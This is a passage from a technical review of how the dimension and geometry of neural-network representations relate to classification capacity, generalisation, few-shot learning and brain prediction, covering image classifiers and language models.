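Most of the evidence connecting dimension with classification difficulty is correlational, but manifold capacity theory derives a connection. It gives a formula for how many classes a linear classifier can separate using one layer's activations, and the formula includes the dimension of the individual classes. Classes are easier to separate when each has lower dimension or less spread in its activations, and a network can improve one of these while worsening the other.

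### How many points a linear classifier can separate

A two-way linear classifier multiplies each of $N$ activations by a weight, adds up the results and checks the sign. Take $P$ points and label each one plus or minus by tossing a coin. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the $2^P$ possible labellings such a classifier can reproduce. If the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ of them are linearly independent, the number is

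$$C(P,N)=2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

For four points in a plane, this gives $2(1+3)=8$ separable labellings out of 16. Dividing by $2^P$ gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, which equals the chance of getting at most $N-1$ heads in $P-1$ coin tosses. This chance is exactly one half when $P=2N$ and falls sharply as $P$ passes that point. With 100 activations, it is over 99.99% for 150 points, 50% for 200 and under 0.1% for 250. The capacity of a linear classifier is therefore about two points per activation.

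### From points to classes

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended the theory from single points to class manifolds, each containing many points that must all get the same label. They label each of $P$ classes plus or minus at random. For CIFAR-10, cats, ships and frogs might be plus and the other seven classes minus. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio $\alpha=P/N$ at which a linear classifier can typically put every point of every class on the correct side.

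If every class shrinks to a single point, the capacity is 2, as in Cover's result. At the other extreme, each class fills a flat $D$-dimensional surface that extends without limit. The classifier's weight vector then has to be perpendicular to all $D$ directions of every class, because otherwise its output would change sign somewhere on the surface. This uses up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions, and the classifier has to separate $P$ points in the $N-PD$ that remain. Setting $P=2(N-PD)$ gives

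$$\alpha=\frac{2}{1+2D}.$$

For ten-dimensional classes, that is one class per 10.5 activations. Real classes have a finite size, so their capacity lies between the two extremes.

### The points that hold the boundary in place

Most points in a class don't affect where the boundary goes. Near capacity, the weight vector is a weighted sum of at most one point from each class, called that class's anchor point. The anchor point can be one of the class's own points or a weighted average of several. It depends on the other classes' positions and labels, so varying these produces a distribution of anchor points.

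Let $s$ be the displacement of the anchor point from the centre of its class, measured in units of the centre's distance from the origin. Let $t$ be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, which represents the combined influence of the other classes. Chung and colleagues define the radius and dimension of the class as

$$R^2=\big\langle\|s\|^2\big\rangle,\qquad D=\Big\langle\Big(t\cdot\frac{s}{\|s\|}\Big)^2\Big\rangle,$$

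where the brackets are averages over $t$. In a round ball, the anchor point can move in any direction in response to $t$, and $D$ is the ordinary dimension of the ball. In a thin needle, the anchor point stays near the long axis, so $D$ is close to 1.

$D$ depends on how large the class is compared with its distance from the origin, as well as on its shape. For a small ellipsoid evenly filled with points, $D$ is the participation ratio of the class, and for a larger one it is higher. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with 10 axes of length $r$ and 190 of length $0.1r$. Its participation ratio is about 14 at any size. By their formula, $D$ is also about 14 when $r$ is small, but it rises to 19 at $r=1$ and 192 at $r=10$. When the main axes are very long, the weight vector has to be almost perpendicular to them, and the short axes start to matter.

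### The capacity formula

For classes with a dimension of about 5 or more, the capacity is close to that of round balls with the same $R$ and $D$:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\approx\frac{1}{1+R^2}\int_{-\infty}^{R\sqrt{D}}\big(R\sqrt{D}-t\big)^2\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt.$$

At $R=0$ the right side is $1/2$, which gives Cover's capacity of 2. When $R\sqrt{D}$ is well above 1, the formula reduces to

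$$\alpha\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

The table applies this simpler version to the input and last hidden layer of a trained AlexNet, using values close to those measured in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020).

| Radius | Dimension | Capacity per activation | Classes separable with 4,096 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80 | 0.019 | 77 |
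| 0.8 | 80 | 0.032 | 131 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 0.076 | 309 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.128 | 525 |

Reducing the dimension from 80 to 20 quadruples the capacity, while reducing the radius from 1.4 to 0.8 multiplies it by only 1.7. When the radius is very large, the capacity approaches $1/D$ and the radius hardly matters. When the radius is small, capacity depends on the product $R\sqrt{D}$, as *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) also notes. Halving the radius then helps as much as dividing the dimension by four.

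Ranking classes by dimension alone can therefore give the wrong order. The full formula gives a capacity of about 1.7 for classes with a dimension of 100 and a radius of 0.01, but only 0.33 for classes with a dimension of 5 and a radius of 1.

### ImageNet classes in trained and untrained networks

Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They sampled 4,096 units in each layer and used two kinds of manifold. The first kind was a set of photographs of one class, either all of them (about 1,000) or the 10% that a trained AlexNet assigned to the class most confidently. They used 50 classes at a time. The second kind was a set of versions of a single photograph, shifted or sheared by varying amounts.

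In all three networks, capacity rose from input to output, mostly in the last few layers. For the photographs, it started at the level expected of random points and ended about ten times higher. For the most strongly distorted single photographs, it increased almost a hundredfold. In AlexNet, the dimension of the most typical photographs fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20, and their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. In some cases, the dimension rose in the middle layers before it fell.

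The same AlexNet with random weights improved capacity, radius and dimension only slightly. Shuffling the photographs among the classes removed the improvement even in the trained network. The low dimension near the output therefore comes from training, and it holds for the true classes but not for arbitrary sets of 100 photographs.

The high dimension near the input is less informative about the photographs. For $M$ random points per class, the theory predicts a radius of $\sqrt{\pi-1}\approx1.46$ and a dimension of about $0.73M$, or 73 for 100 points, which is not far from what Cohen and colleagues measured. The dimension at the pixels therefore depends mostly on how many images they used, and the fall from input to output would probably look larger with more images.

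To test whether radius and dimension account for the capacity, Cohen and colleagues replaced each class with a ball of the same radius and dimension, and the capacity hardly changed. They then kept the radius at its value for the pixels and let only the dimension change from layer to layer. This reproduced 90% of the actual capacity in the early layers and 55% in the last ones. When they let only the radius change, capacity improved little. In these networks, lower dimension was the main reason the classes became easier to separate.

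### Correlated classes and new images

The original theory assumes that classes lie in random, unrelated positions. In real networks, the class centres often point in similar directions, which lowers the capacity for random labellings. Cohen and colleagues extended the theory by removing the directions that the centres share before computing the radius and dimension. When they moved the centres to random positions without changing the classes' shapes, capacity rose, especially in the first layers.

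In trained networks, the correlations between centres fell from layer to layer. In the untrained AlexNet they stayed high, probably in part because random ReLU layers push all inputs towards a common direction. A measure of dimension within classes would not detect this difference.

Individual operations often have opposing effects. ReLU tended to raise the dimension of a class while lowering its radius and the correlations between class centres. Max-pooling lowered the dimension and radius but usually raised the correlations. In trained networks, sequences of convolution, ReLU and pooling tended to lower all three.

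Capacity also doesn't measure accuracy on new images. An input image has 150,528 values, so by Cover's count a linear classifier on the raw pixels could separate about 3,000 classes of 100 photographs each. That is far more than the 525 in the last row of the table, but the classifier would have to memorise the photographs and be of little use for new ones. The trained network's advantage is that it needs far fewer activations per class. Cohen and colleagues expect layers with a lower radius and dimension to generalise better, but they didn't test this.

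### Grouping the same images by true and random labels

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues used the theory to locate memorisation. In their main experiment, they randomised the labels of half the images in CIFAR-100 and trained a VGG-16 without weight decay until it had memorised nearly all the random labels. They then analysed the images with randomised labels twice, grouping them first by the random labels and then by the true ones. Each analysis used 100 classes with 50 images per class.

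When test accuracy peaked, the images grouped by true label were easier to separate in deeper layers, where the groups also had smaller radius and dimension. The network had learned features that suited these images even though it was training on the wrong labels for them. The same images grouped by random label had a capacity near $2/50=0.04$, the value for unstructured points.

By the end of training, the random groups had become much easier to separate, with a lower radius and dimension, but only in the last layers. Capacity for the true groups had fallen in those layers, while the early layers had barely changed. A low dimension within classes therefore shows that a layer has organised the images by some set of labels, but those labels may be meaningless.

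If memorisation is mostly in the last layers, undoing the changes there should restore accuracy on new images. Stephenson and colleagues reset the weights of the last convolutional layer to an earlier epoch and left everything else unchanged, including the three layers after it. The network's accuracy on test images rose to more than 90% of its peak.

They attribute the delay in memorisation to the gradients early in training. Each image's contribution to the gradient for its labelled class depends on how its activations differ from the average over all images. Images that truly belong to the same class tend to differ from the average in similar ways, so their contributions add up. Images with random labels differ in unrelated ways, so their contributions mostly cancel. With 250 such images per class, the average of their contributions is about 6% as large as a typical single contribution.

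Dimension also followed test accuracy in another experiment, in which Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels randomised. As the networks became wider, test accuracy improved, got worse and then improved again, a pattern known as double descent. The dimension of the test classes at the end of training fell, rose and fell again, while radius and the correlations between centres changed steadily in one direction. This supports a link between dimension and generalisation, though only across networks that differ in width.

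### Equal capacity with different dimensions

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, used capacity to measure how much a network's features adapt to its task. They trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, varying a setting that moves training from lazy to rich. Richer training increased capacity on test images. The images and labels were the same throughout, so the differences in capacity come from the networks' representations, not the data.

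They also proved a direct link between capacity and accuracy for a two-layer network after a single step of gradient descent. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, a larger step gives a higher capacity, and accuracy is an increasing function of capacity. This network is much simpler than a fully trained image classifier.

In experiments with small networks, moderately rich training reduced both radius and dimension. Very rich training reduced dimension further but increased the radius. Recurrent networks trained on standard neuroscience tasks showed the same trade-off. They reached about the same final capacity whether their initial connections had low or high rank, but those that started with low rank ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension. By the simple formula, classes with a radius of 0.8 and a dimension of 20 have the same capacity as classes with a radius of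 1.4 and a dimension of about 12. Comparing dimension alone would wrongly suggest that the second set is easier to separate.

The features can also become too specialised. Chou and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new linear classifier to their activations for CIFAR-100. Richer training at first improved this classifier's accuracy, but the richest training greatly reduced it, even though the networks still did well on CIFAR-10. The causes included a larger radius for the CIFAR-100 classes and, in ResNet-18, a higher dimension, so low dimension for the classes a network was trained on doesn't guarantee low dimension for others.

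### What counts as easy to separate

A low capacity doesn't necessarily mean that the best linear classifier makes many errors. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two classes whose points follow bell curves around centres at $-\mu$ and $\mu$ on a horizontal axis. The best classifier uses only the horizontal position, so vertical spread doesn't affect its accuracy. With $\mu=2$ and a horizontal standard deviation of 1, it is 97.7% accurate whether the vertical standard deviation is 0.1 or 10. A classifier that uses the position along a diagonal is also 97.7% accurate when the vertical standard deviation is 0.1, but only 58% accurate when it is 10.

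Capacity reflects how well classes stay separate when projected onto random directions. This matters if a classifier has few examples from which to find the best direction, or if one layer has to serve many tasks. It matters less when a classifier has plenty of data for a single task.

*Two Speeds of Learning* also notes that the assumptions of the original theory often fail for real data. The replacement theory works directly with the measured classes and calculates how many random directions are enough to keep them separable. This number is the critical dimension, and a lower value means a higher capacity. In a related formula, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) multiplies $(1+R^{-2})/D$ by a third factor, so radius and dimension alone do not determine capacity. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends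 the approach from class labels to continuous quantities.

The newer measure shows gradual change during grokking, where a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. In small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition, radius and dimension both fell during training. Between 20% and 80% of the fall in critical dimension for the training data came before test accuracy began its sudden rise, as did 5% to 50% of the fall for the test data. Much of the change in geometry can therefore happen before it visibly affects test accuracy.

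### Low dimension within classes, high dimension between them

According to the theory, low dimension within each class makes classes easier to separate, but low dimension in the whole cloud of activations does not. If ten classes have collapsed to points evenly spaced around a circle, a linear classifier can still identify all ten. But a straight line can produce only 92 of the 1,024 ways to divide them between two sides, those in which each side is an unbroken arc.

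If the ten points instead form the simplex of neural collapse, a linear classifier can produce all 1,024 groupings. Each class has dimension zero in both arrangements, but the simplex has a participation ratio of 9 rather than 2 and allows far more groupings.

Cohen and colleagues point out that placing related classes close together can help with particular groupings, even though it lowers the capacity for random ones. For example, a network that puts all the animals in CIFAR-10 near one another makes it easy to separate animals from vehicles, but harder to separate a mixed group of cats, ships and frogs from everything else.

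## Studies in which higher dimension goes with better performance

Ansuini and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers with a lower TwoNN dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. Later studies that used the participation ratio mostly found that networks with a higher dimension did better. They classified images more accurately, predicted brain activity better or learned new classes from fewer examples. Both results can be true because the studies measured different kinds of variation in different sets of networks.

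### Fifty-two ImageNet classifiers

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 ready-made ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, including ResNets, small networks designed for phones, and vision transformers. Their accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 85.8%. Yadav passed 2,000 images through each network and computed the participation ratio of its final representation.

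The correlation between participation ratio and accuracy was 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.64 on CIFAR-10. Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so Yadav also computed partial correlations that control linearly for the logarithm of the number of weights. These were higher, at 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result is easier to interpret because the networks have outputs for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and Yadav doesn't describe how they classified images into CIFAR-10's ten classes.

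Yadav also trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

| Network | Accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 95.3% | 4.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 3.5 |
| ResNet-18 (variant) | 91.8% | 3.2 |
| VGG-13 | 91.1% | 3.0 |
| VGG-11 | 89.5% | 2.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.8% | 2.4 |
| ShuffleNet-v2 | 88.2% | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.8% | 2.2 |
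| MobileNetV3-Small | 84.0% | 1.9 |

The correlation between participation ratio and accuracy in this table is about 0.98. All the participation ratios are well below 9, the value for ten fully collapsed classes. The more accurate networks may therefore simply have spread their variance more evenly over the nine directions between classes.

Text classifiers show the opposite correlation, but their results also fit the idea that better networks are closer to the collapsed value, whether they reach it from above or below. Yadav trained eight language networks to label sentences as positive or negative and found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and participation ratio. The ratio fell from 4.43 in the least accurate network to 1.27 in the most accurate, and the collapsed value for two classes is 1. In a three-class task with four networks, the correlation was −0.94, and the most accurate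 network had a ratio of 1.89, close to the collapsed value of 2.

However, one of Yadav's own results doesn't fit this pattern. A ResNet-18 used in a later experiment had a participation ratio of 9.8 and an accuracy of 86.8%, while the ResNet-18 in the table had a participation ratio of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4%. Yadav doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the training or from exactly where the participation ratio was measured.

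### Higher output dimension and stronger compression

Yadav found that accurate networks also compress more from the first layer to the last. The measure of compression is

$$\mathcal{C}=\ln\frac{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{last}}}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{first}}},$$

which is negative when the participation ratio falls. Its correlation with accuracy on ImageNet was −0.65, or −0.71 after controlling for size.

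This correlation and the one between high final dimension and good performance can both hold if accurate networks start with a much higher dimension, because $\mathcal{C}$ also depends on the first layer. For example, a network that goes from 100 dimensions to 20 ends higher than one that goes from 20 to 10, but it also compresses more ($\mathcal{C}=-1.61$ against $-0.69$). The starting dimension depends partly on the architecture, since some networks begin with small filters and others with large patches of the image.

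The accurate networks also had a higher maximum dimension and a lower minimum dimension across their layers. Depth could explain some of this, because a network with more layers has more chances to reach an extreme value. Depth had a correlation of 0.64 with ImageNet accuracy, and controlling for the number of weights doesn't remove it.

### Adding noise and removing directions

Yadav claims that the relationship is causal, based on two experiments with networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one, Yadav added random noise to the activations that feed the final classifier. The participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes across three networks.

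In the noise experiment, higher dimension went with lower accuracy, so the experiment can't support the claim that higher dimension improves accuracy. It also doesn't show that higher dimension is harmful, because noise affects both measures. Noise causes errors directly by pushing images across the boundaries between classes, and it also spreads variance over all the units. Anything else that grows with the noise would correlate with the errors too. In ResNet-18, the participation ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229 while accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet-121, accuracy fell by 75.7 points, so this network has a large influence on the pooled correlation.

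In the other experiment, Yadav kept only the principal components with the most variance. Keeping nine of 512 components preserved ResNet-18's accuracy almost exactly, but keeping eight lowered it by about 3 points. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 also kept their accuracy with nine and lost 2 to 3 points with eight. Ten equally spaced class averages span nine dimensions, so the experiment is good evidence that the classifiers rely on the directions between those averages. But removing the other directions only preserved accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that lowering the dimension improves it.

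A simple calculation shows that the participation ratio of the last hidden layer can't by itself determine accuracy. If $z$ is the vector of activations and $W$ the matrix of the final classifier's weights, then for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Wz=(WA^{-1})(Az).$$

Replacing the features $z$ with $Az$ and the linear classifier's weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every prediction unchanged. But $A$ can stretch one direction until the participation ratio is close to 1, or equalise the variances until the ratio matches the number of directions in use. The ratio can therefore at most correlate with something else that affects accuracy, such as how training arranged the classes.

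### Features that predict visual cortex

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, tested networks as models of the brain. They used the activations of 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks to predict, by linear regression, the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area involved in recognising objects. They scored each layer's predictions on images left out of the regression. They computed each layer's participation ratio separately, from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, after averaging each channel over the image.

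Layers with a higher participation ratio predicted the neurons' activity better. Elmoznino and Bonner also found this correlation when they compared the same layer across networks, so neither depth nor the number of units can fully explain it. The correlation held separately for networks trained with labels, networks trained without labels and untrained networks. A similar relationship appeared in brain scans of people, but not in the first visual area of monkeys.

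Trained networks had a higher participation ratio than untrained ones, the reverse of what Whittaker and colleagues found in their fluid classifiers. Averaging over positions may contribute to the difference, since many random filters respond to overall brightness, so their averages would vary together. The tasks also differ, and a network that has to recognise 1,000 categories needs more features than one that separates turbulence from chaos.

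A network with more varied features is more likely to contain ones that help predict brain activity, and a regression can pick those out and give the others little weight. Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations suggest that high-dimensional networks should have this advantage even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional.

Which dimensions a network has also matters. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reduced networks to fewer than ten dimensions each, keeping those most shared with other networks. This had little effect on the networks' similarity to representations in the human brain. Mahner and colleagues found that models whose factors reappear more consistently in other models predict the monkey's neurons better, with a correlation of 0.74. A high participation ratio may therefore help mainly because it makes a network more likely to contain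 these common features.

The participation ratio can also miss features that a network represents only weakly. *Representation Biases* describes networks that give more variance to features that are simpler or more common in the training data. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that information about images in the brain extends over thousands of dimensions with steadily decreasing variance. Most of these dimensions would barely affect the participation ratio.

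### Learning a new class from a few examples

High-dimensional networks were also better at learning new categories. Elmoznino and Bonner ran the networks on 50 photographs from each of 50 categories that they hadn't been trained on. For each layer, they averaged the activations in each category to get a prototype, then assigned every new photograph to the category with the nearest prototype. Layers with a higher participation ratio classified more photographs correctly.

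Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, had already derived why this could happen. Their theory covers two new classes, $a$ and $b$, with $m$ training examples of each. The error on class $a$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio. For classes of equal radius, this is approximately

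$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m}+\dfrac{O_b}{m}+O_a}}.$$

Here $S$ is the squared distance between the class centres divided by the squared radius of the class, and $D_a$ is the participation ratio of class $a$ alone. $O_a$ and $O_b$ measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres.

Higher dimension reduces error through the term $1/(D_a m)$. A prototype based on a few examples deviates randomly from the true centre, and so does a test image. If the two deviations point in similar or opposite directions, they change the distance between the image and the prototype, which can cause an error. In high dimensions, two random deviations are nearly perpendicular, so these errors are less common.

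For example, if $S=0.5$ and the overlap terms are negligible, the predicted error with one training example is about 21% for a ten-dimensional class and 6% for a 40-dimensional one. Giving the ten-dimensional class four examples instead of one has the same effect as quadrupling its dimension. Kishida, in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, calls this the dimension-limited regime. With many examples, the first two terms under the square root vanish and only $O_a$ remains, so the direct benefit of dimension disappears. Some indirect benefit may survive, because higher-dimensional classes tend to vary less along the line between their centres.

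Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using pairs from 1,000 categories the network had never seen. With five examples of each category, a prototype classifier was 98.6% accurate on the trained network's last hidden layer, compared with 66% on the pixels and only about 56% on the last hidden layer of an untrained network. Guessing would give 50%. The untrained network's random layers therefore made the categories harder to learn than they were from the pixels.

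In the trained network, the dimension within each class rose sharply in the early layers and fell in the last ones. Few-shot accuracy kept improving during the fall because the classes moved further apart. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found this trade-off across brain regions and network layers, with a correlation of −0.86 between the average dimension of the classes and the distance between them. The trade-off also appeared in untrained networks, but there the two effects largely cancelled, so the signal-to-noise ratio didn't improve from the first layer to the last. High dimension within classes therefore doesn't help if the class centres move too close together.

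Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, contrast this theory of few-shot learning with manifold capacity, which falls as the dimension within classes rises. A few-shot classifier uses only the estimated class centres and can tolerate some errors, whereas capacity is defined for classification without errors. A class can therefore be easy to learn from five photographs and still use much of a linear classifier's capacity.

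### Why the correlations have opposite signs

These studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Networks | Measure | Performance | Higher dimension goes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | 14 ImageNet classifiers | TwoNN, all classes | ImageNet | worse performance |
| Yadav | 52 ImageNet classifiers | Participation ratio, all classes | ImageNet | better performance |
| Yadav | 8 text classifiers | Participation ratio, all classes | The training task | worse performance |
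| Elmoznino and Bonner | 46 networks, mostly ResNets | Participation ratio, all classes | Brain prediction, new classes | better performance |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Theory, tested on several networks | Participation ratio, one class | New classes, few examples | better performance |

**Linear and neighbour-based estimates.** The choice of estimator can't fully explain why results differ, since Yadav used only the participation ratio and found that higher dimension went with better performance in some cases and worse performance in others. The two types of estimate can also agree. Sorscher and colleagues compared a trained network with the monkey's visual areas, then repeated the comparison with nonlinear estimates of intrinsic dimension and got consistent results.

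**Variation between and within classes.** When classes form tight clusters, the participation ratio mostly reflects the directions between classes, while TwoNN mostly reflects the variation within them. An accurate network could therefore have a high participation ratio and a low TwoNN estimate. This fits Yadav's finding that CIFAR-10 classifiers need nine components. It also explains why the relationship between dimension and performance changes sign for two-class tasks, which have only one direction between classes.

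This explanation has to change slightly for the 0.94 correlation, because Ansuini and colleagues' sample had only about two images per category, so many images didn't have two neighbours from their own category. If an image has one close neighbour and all the others are much farther away, the ratio of its second-neighbour distance to its first is large, which lowers the TwoNN estimate. For example, if the estimate would otherwise be 20, but a quarter of the images have a second neighbour 20% farther away than the first, the average logarithm of the ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.083 and the estimate falls to 12. Tighter classes could therefore lower the estimate even if the dimension within each class stayed the same.

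The choice of networks can clearly change the correlation a study finds between dimension and performance, but this choice alone doesn't predict whether the correlation will be positive or negative. Elmoznino and Bonner warn against comparing dimensions across very different architectures, because design choices such as normalisation change the spread of variance independently of learning. They discuss an earlier comparison of highly varied networks that found no correlation between dimension and brain prediction. Yadav's 52 networks are just as varied, yet the CIFAR-10 table shows a strong positive correlation between dimension and accuracy. Within that table, the dimension of the standard ResNets falls from 4.1 to 3.8 to 3.5 as they get deeper, the same trend with depth that Ansuini and colleagues found in their ResNets. The 50 copies of VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues trained had almost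 no correlation between dimension and accuracy.

**The training task and new tasks.** To explain why their results conflict with those of Ansuini and colleagues, Elmoznino and Bonner favour the idea that differences within a category, which a classifier can discard, may be useful for new tasks. *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex* (Bonner, Elmoznino and Conwell, 2024) provides some support. Among 492 networks, the best models of human visual cortex had classes that were high-dimensional but still well separated. However, this idea can't explain why Yadav found the opposite relationship between dimension and performance from Ansuini and colleagues when both tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet itself. Also, networks that do well on the categories they were trained on tend to do well on new ones, with a correlation of 0.92 in Sorscher and colleagues'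 comparison of architectures.

The distinction between dimension between classes and dimension within classes has the best support, because it explains why dimension can correlate either positively or negatively with performance on the training task, and why accuracy drops below nine components. The choice of networks probably affects how strong the correlations are. We still need the distinction between old and new tasks to explain why high dimension within classes can help when there are only a few examples.

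### An experiment that would decide

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would use ImageNet classifiers from several families, plus many ResNet-50s trained with settings varied enough to produce a wide range of accuracies. The experimenter would use many images from every class to compute the participation ratio and TwoNN in the last hidden layer, once for the class averages and once for the images of each class separately. The experimenter would then correlate all four numbers with ImageNet accuracy and with five-shot accuracy on new classes.

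If the estimator is responsible for the conflicting results, the participation ratio and TwoNN should correlate with accuracy in opposite directions even when computed on the same points. If the kind of variation is responsible, both measures should rise with ImageNet accuracy when computed on class averages and fall with it when computed on images within a class. A correlation that disappears among the ResNet-50s would suggest that the choice of networks is responsible. If the new task is responsible, the dimension within classes should correlate negatively with ImageNet accuracy but positively with five-shot accuracy, after accounting for the distance between classes.

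## Language models before and after training

A language model is also a classifier, because it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The correct label is the token that came next, so no one has to label the text. Researchers have applied the same dimension estimators to language models as to image classifiers. Whether training raises or lowers the dimension again depends on the measure and the layer, and also on which early checkpoint researchers treat as untrained.

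### More classes than units

If $h$ is the vector of activations in the last layer and $w_i$ the classifier's weights for token $i$, the model gives that token the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{w_i\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}}.$$

The loss, or surprisal, is $-\ln p_i$ for the token that came next. It is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. Image classifiers usually train on the same loss, but a language model has far more classes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 128,000 classes, one for each token in its vocabulary, but only 4,096 units per layer. The simplex of neural collapse needs one dimension fewer than there are classes, so it can't fit. The same context can also precede many different tokens, so the activations have to encode a set of probabilities.

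Most studies reduce a text to one point per layer by keeping only the activations of its last token. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole text, and the model uses it to predict the next token. *Less is More*, a 2025 paper on monitoring language models, instead estimates a local dimension for the activations of individual tokens. As Schulte and Rügamer pointed out, these finite sets of points all have dimension zero by the strict definition, so any estimate depends on the chosen scale.

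Keeping only the last token makes the estimate depend on which words end the passages. In one language model, Osman and colleagues found a higher Gride estimate for passages ending in nouns than for passages ending in prepositions in nearly every layer, but their sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher estimate.

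### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the effective dimension of representations in five models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo and OPT. They took 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection, and applied Gride to 10,000 passages at a time. In four of the models, the estimate began to rise around layer 6 or 7 of 32, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Even at the peak, the estimates were orders of magnitude below the 4,096 units in each layer.

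To see what changes at the peak, they compared neighbours between layers. For each passage, they found its nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and looked up that neighbour's rank in layer $B$. The information imbalance is

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N}\times\text{average rank in }B.$$

The imbalance is close to 0 if the same passages are neighbours in both layers and close to 1 if the two sets of neighbours are unrelated. The imbalance from the middle layers to the first layer was highest around the dimension peak, so passages that were close together near the peak had not been close together at the input. By contrast, passages had largely the same neighbours in the peak layers of different models.

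As the dimension rose, small classifiers trained on the activations got worse at predicting sentence length. On harder tasks, such as detecting that two adjacent words had been swapped, they reached or nearly reached their best accuracy in the layers where the dimension peaked. Accuracy at recognising toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews also levelled off there, and it stayed high in later layers although the dimension fell again. The peak therefore marks roughly where this information first becomes easy to extract, but retaining it doesn't require a high dimension.

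Models with a higher peak tended to predict the next token better, with a correlation of −0.46 between maximum dimension and surprisal ($p=0.09$). An earlier peak was more strongly associated with better prediction, with a correlation of 0.65 between the layer where the peak starts and surprisal ($p=0.01$). Both correlations come from 15 combinations of model and text collection, which aren't independent because there were only five models. OPT, whose peak is unusually late, supplies three of the points.

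The relationship can reverse in the last layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama models with a lower last-layer dimension did better on its tasks, but calls the measure only a weak proxy for how well a model generalises. The two results are compatible because a model can reach a higher dimension than other models in its middle layers and still have a lower one in its last layer.

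Cheng and colleagues also tested shuffled text, putting all the tokens of a collection in random order before cutting it into passages. This preserves how often each token occurs but destroys grammar and meaning. The estimate then stayed low in every layer, so the peak depends on the text as well as on the trained weights. Part of the difference could come from scale, because they chose Gride's neighbour rank separately for each case. For Llama on novels, it was 32 with ordinary text and 128 with shuffled text. But halving or doubling the rank changed their main results very little, so scale is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

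### Word combinations and word order

The number of free choices in natural text is unknown, so in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template, in which a person with some job does something to an animal and then to another person. Each slot had its own list of 50 words. In the freest version, the program chose every word independently, which they count as 12 free choices. In the other versions, it chose groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together, leaving six, four or three choices. Every version used each word equally often.

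They ran 10,000 sentences at a time through Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models of seven sizes. They estimated dimension with TwoNN and by counting the principal components needed for 99% of the variance. They also shuffled the words within each sentence. To roughly measure each dataset's surface complexity, they compressed it with gzip, a standard file-compression program.

| Change to the sentences | TwoNN | Components for 99% | Compressed size |
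|---|---|---|---|
| More free choices | rises | rises | rises |
| Shuffled words | falls | rises | rises |

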